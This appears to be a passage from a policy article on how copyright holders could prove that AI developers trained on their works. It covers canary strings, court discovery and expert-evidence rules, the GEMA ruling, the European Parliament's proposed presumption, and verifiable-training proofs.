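In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant material from the other before trial through discovery. The federal rules require these demands to be proportionate to the case. To reach discovery, the plaintiff needs a complaint that plausibly alleges copying. A canary is most useful here if the developer denies using the site. If the developer admits to collecting much of the public web, the plaintiff may not need one. A plaintiff who relies on a canary should ask the court to keep the string out of the public file.

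Inspections take place under tight restrictions. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, the authors' case mentioned earlier, the parties agreed that the plaintiffs' representatives would examine the data at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a secured computer without internet access.

The New York Times and the Daily News, which are suing OpenAI in New York, searched its training data on two virtual machines. They told the court that their lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since 1 November 2024. On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the search results stored on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of them, but without the original folder structure and file names. The newspapers said they could therefore no longer use those results to show where their articles had gone into OpenAI's models. They said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI blamed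 a change of settings that the newspapers had requested.

A distinctive string on every page would have made the articles easier to find, if it had survived data cleaning. But the case also depends on whether the copying was fair use. McSherry and Noble (2026) announced in *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone* that the Electronic Frontier Foundation had filed a brief on that question in the combined litigation on 30 October.

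### Would a judge admit the test?

At trial, an expert would have to present the canary test. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side calling the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested what judges might consider:

- whether anyone has tested the method, and whether it has been through peer review
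- its known or potential error rate, and any standards for carrying it out
- whether scientists in the field generally accept it

A registered canary does well on the second point, because the random draw limits the false positive rate and the registered file contains the rules of the test. The developer's lawyers would probably ask whether the draw was really random, whether the string had leaked, and how many other, unreported tests the owner had run.

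Tests on unmarked works are easier to challenge. Their error rates are reliable only if the comparison set is fair, and a defendant could quote the title of the paper by Zhang and colleagues, which says that membership inference attacks "cannot prove" that a model was trained on particular data. Zhang and colleagues do accept random canaries as sound evidence.

The expert also has to avoid presenting the p-value as the chance that the developer did not use the article, a mistake known in criminal trials as the prosecutor's fallacy. A civil court has to decide whether the developer more likely than not used the article, so it has to consider the p-value together with the other evidence.

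No court is publicly known to have ruled on a canary or a membership inference test as proof of training. The closest ruling may be a German judgment from November 2025 on word-for-word recitation. GEMA, a music rights society, showed that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court held that the lyrics were too long and complex to have been reproduced by chance, and that OpenAI's models contained copies of them. A judge can compare two sets of lyrics without help, but would have to rely on an expert if the evidence were only that a canary ranked first among 10,000 candidates.

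### Presuming that the developer used the work

The European Parliament wants to spare rights holders much of this effort. On 10 March 2026, it adopted the resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. In it, Parliament asks the Commission to propose a "rebuttable presumption" against AI providers that don't fully meet their transparency duties. A court would assume that such a provider had used the protected works, either in training or by looking them up to answer questions, unless the provider proved otherwise. If the rights holder won, the provider would also pay reasonable legal costs.

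The resolution isn't law, and it relies on much stricter transparency duties than providers have now. Parliament wants providers to itemise every protected work used in training, while the current template requires them to list only the largest 10% of scraped domains.

The European Commission doesn't commit to a presumption in its written reply, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright*. It says it will "explore the need for complementary mechanisms" to help rights holders get information, and will investigate ways to strengthen their position in enforcing their rights. It has since consulted on copyright, including the use of protected content in AI. The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) gives the deadline for responses as 3 November. Satellifacts' *Commission européenne / Droit d'auteur*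 (2026) reports that the Commission is considering "targeted" changes to the law.

*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, counts a presumption among the "major barriers to data access" that Europe's opt-out system avoids. It estimates that the opt-out system preserves €942 billion of potential extra GDP by 2035, compared with a system in which developers need permission for every work. A presumption wouldn't require permission, so this figure doesn't measure its cost. Creative Commons, the organization behind the open licences, responded to the consultation with *Key Issues* (2026), which asks instead for an EU registry of opt-outs and best practices for using the existing template.

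A presumption could also be unfair to a developer that never used the work. The developer would need complete records of its training data to prove that it hadn't, and a small company with poor records might lose to anyone who sued. But only the developer can keep such records, and at present it may be better off without them.

A bill introduced in the French Senate in December 2025 would create a presumption that an AI system had used a protected work if some indication from the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. The US TRAIN Act would also create a presumption, but only against developers that ignored a subpoena.

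Under the French bill, a positive canary result could be the indication that shifts the burden of proof to the developer. Under Parliament's proposal, a publisher wouldn't need a canary if the developer had published no list. If the developer had published one, a canary could show that it was incomplete. A canary from an unlisted site rarely contradicts today's summaries. But if the list had to include every protected work, and a model had learned a canary from an unlisted article, that would be strong evidence of an omission, and so a reason to apply the presumption to the publisher's other works.

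A developer trying to rebut the presumption could point out that its model hadn't learned the publisher's canaries. A court should give this little weight unless positive controls showed that the test would have worked.

### A sketch of an official canary programme

Parliament's resolution comes close to proposing official canaries. It suggests that rights holders could watermark their works, and that providers would have to leave the watermarks intact and offer tools to search their training data for the marks. It also proposes the EU's Intellectual Property Office as a trusted intermediary, which would notify rights holders when providers use their works. If providers had to preserve the marks, they could no longer justify removing them as routine cleaning. But a provider has to be able to recognize a mark to preserve it, and could then leave marked pages out of the index it lets others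 search.

Secret canaries would avoid this problem because they test the model rather than an index. The resolution doesn't propose them, so what follows is only a sketch of how a public programme might work.

An independent body, perhaps a national library or the Intellectual Property Office, would recruit websites and give each one its own random string. Some sites would block AI crawlers, some would keep pages behind a login, and some would license their text to developers. A fourth group, the positive controls, would be open sites that developers say they use. Each site would put its string on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 pages, in a visible line such as the article's credits, because extractors often remove hidden code. The body shouldn't use invented facts instead of random strings, because a public authority shouldn't teach chatbots falsehoods.

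To keep the canaries secret, the body would register hashed lists of candidate strings. A public randomness beacon would then choose which strings to use. If every article on a site already carried an ordinary reference code, most of the site's staff wouldn't notice that some of the codes were canaries. A second institution would hold a sealed copy of the strings, along with some spare canaries for confirming results. The AI Office would be a poor choice for either role because it regularly talks to developers, who could accuse it of picking targets.

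Before each test, the body would record the model, the canary and the scoring rules in a public log, using code names for the sites. Testing 200 sites against 30 models would take 6,000 tests, and each would need at least 599,999 alternatives to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 1%. Pooling the results within each of the four groups would reduce this to 120 tests with at least 11,999 alternatives each. Pooling would also suit a regulator that wants to know whether a developer ignores opt-outs in general.

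**Disclosing the results.** A developer whose model tested positive would receive the string in confidence and have, say, 60 days to search its data and explain the result. It might produce a licence, or show that it had collected the text from another site. The body would then publish the result with the developer's explanation and stop using the string. It would also publish negative results, along with the share of positive controls that the test had detected.

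Such a programme would be slow, since strings planted today can only appear in models trained later. It would also need the developers' help with models that don't provide log-probabilities. The Office might be able to obtain that help under Article 92, but only if it had first asked for information and found the answers insufficient.

### Searching the data directly

A court or regulator could answer many questions faster with a searchable index of the training data. Liu, Min and colleagues built such an index in *Infini-gram* (2024). It can count, in a fraction of a second, how often any phrase occurs in trillions of tokens. An index can show that an unmarked novel from 1990 is in the data, how many copies there are and, if it stores web addresses, where they came from. It can also show that a text is absent from the indexed data, which no canary can do.

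Developers would object to giving outsiders unrestricted access to their data, but an index could return only a yes or no, or a count. Exact searches also miss altered copies. The Commission is finishing a study of a registry where owners could record their opt-outs using digital fingerprints, which identify a work by its content. Developers could also use similar fingerprints to search their training data for slightly altered copies.

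Outsiders can't tell from an index alone whether it includes everything the developer used, but secret canaries are a good way to check. If a model has learned a string that the index doesn't contain, the index is probably incomplete, unless the string reached the model through a later cleaning or training step that the index doesn't cover.

Inspection under a court's confidentiality order can reveal more than an index because it can include contracts, crawler logs, filtering code and internal messages. Unlike a canary, these can show that a developer paid for an article or that its engineers knew a source was pirated. But an inspection takes months and usually requires a lawsuit, and the inspectors still depend on the developer to hand over the right files.

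### Proving what went into a model

Some researchers want developers to prove that a particular dataset produced a particular model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer keep a transcript of the training run, with the data in order, the code and settings, and copies of the model saved along the way. A checker picks some of the intervals between saved copies, repeats the training for each, and compares the result with the next saved copy. This takes much less computation than repeating the whole run.

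Forging a training log, as Kong and colleagues did for image classifiers, depends on trying many substitute batches until one fits. This is harder if the developer has to commit in advance to a random seed that fixes the order of the data. A model also briefly remembers its most recent training data especially well, so if a saved copy shows no such memory of the batches that supposedly came just before it, the log is probably false.

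A convincing training transcript could support the claim that a list of sources is complete, which is the claim canaries help with least. If rerunning the training on the listed data gives the same model at every step, a large unlisted source is unlikely. A checker who reruns only a sample of the intervals could still miss a few hidden batches. The checker also needs the data and enough computing power. Even an honest rerun may not match exactly, because different chips round numbers slightly differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to get identical results on different types of chip, but reports tests only on small models such as GPT-2.

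Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer prove that it had trained a model on a particular dataset without revealing the dataset. The developer publishes a hash of the data and a mathematical proof that training on that data produced the model. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this for an image classifier with 10 million weights. Checking the proof took a fraction of a second, but producing it took about 15 minutes for every training step, on batches of 16 images. Commercial language models have thousands of times as many weights, so the method is far from practical for them.

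Even if the developer proved that a newspaper's exact article wasn't in the dataset, the dataset could still contain a copy with one altered letter, because that would count as a different text. The proof also wouldn't show whether the developer had bought, scraped or pirated the data, so someone would still have to read the contracts and crawler logs.
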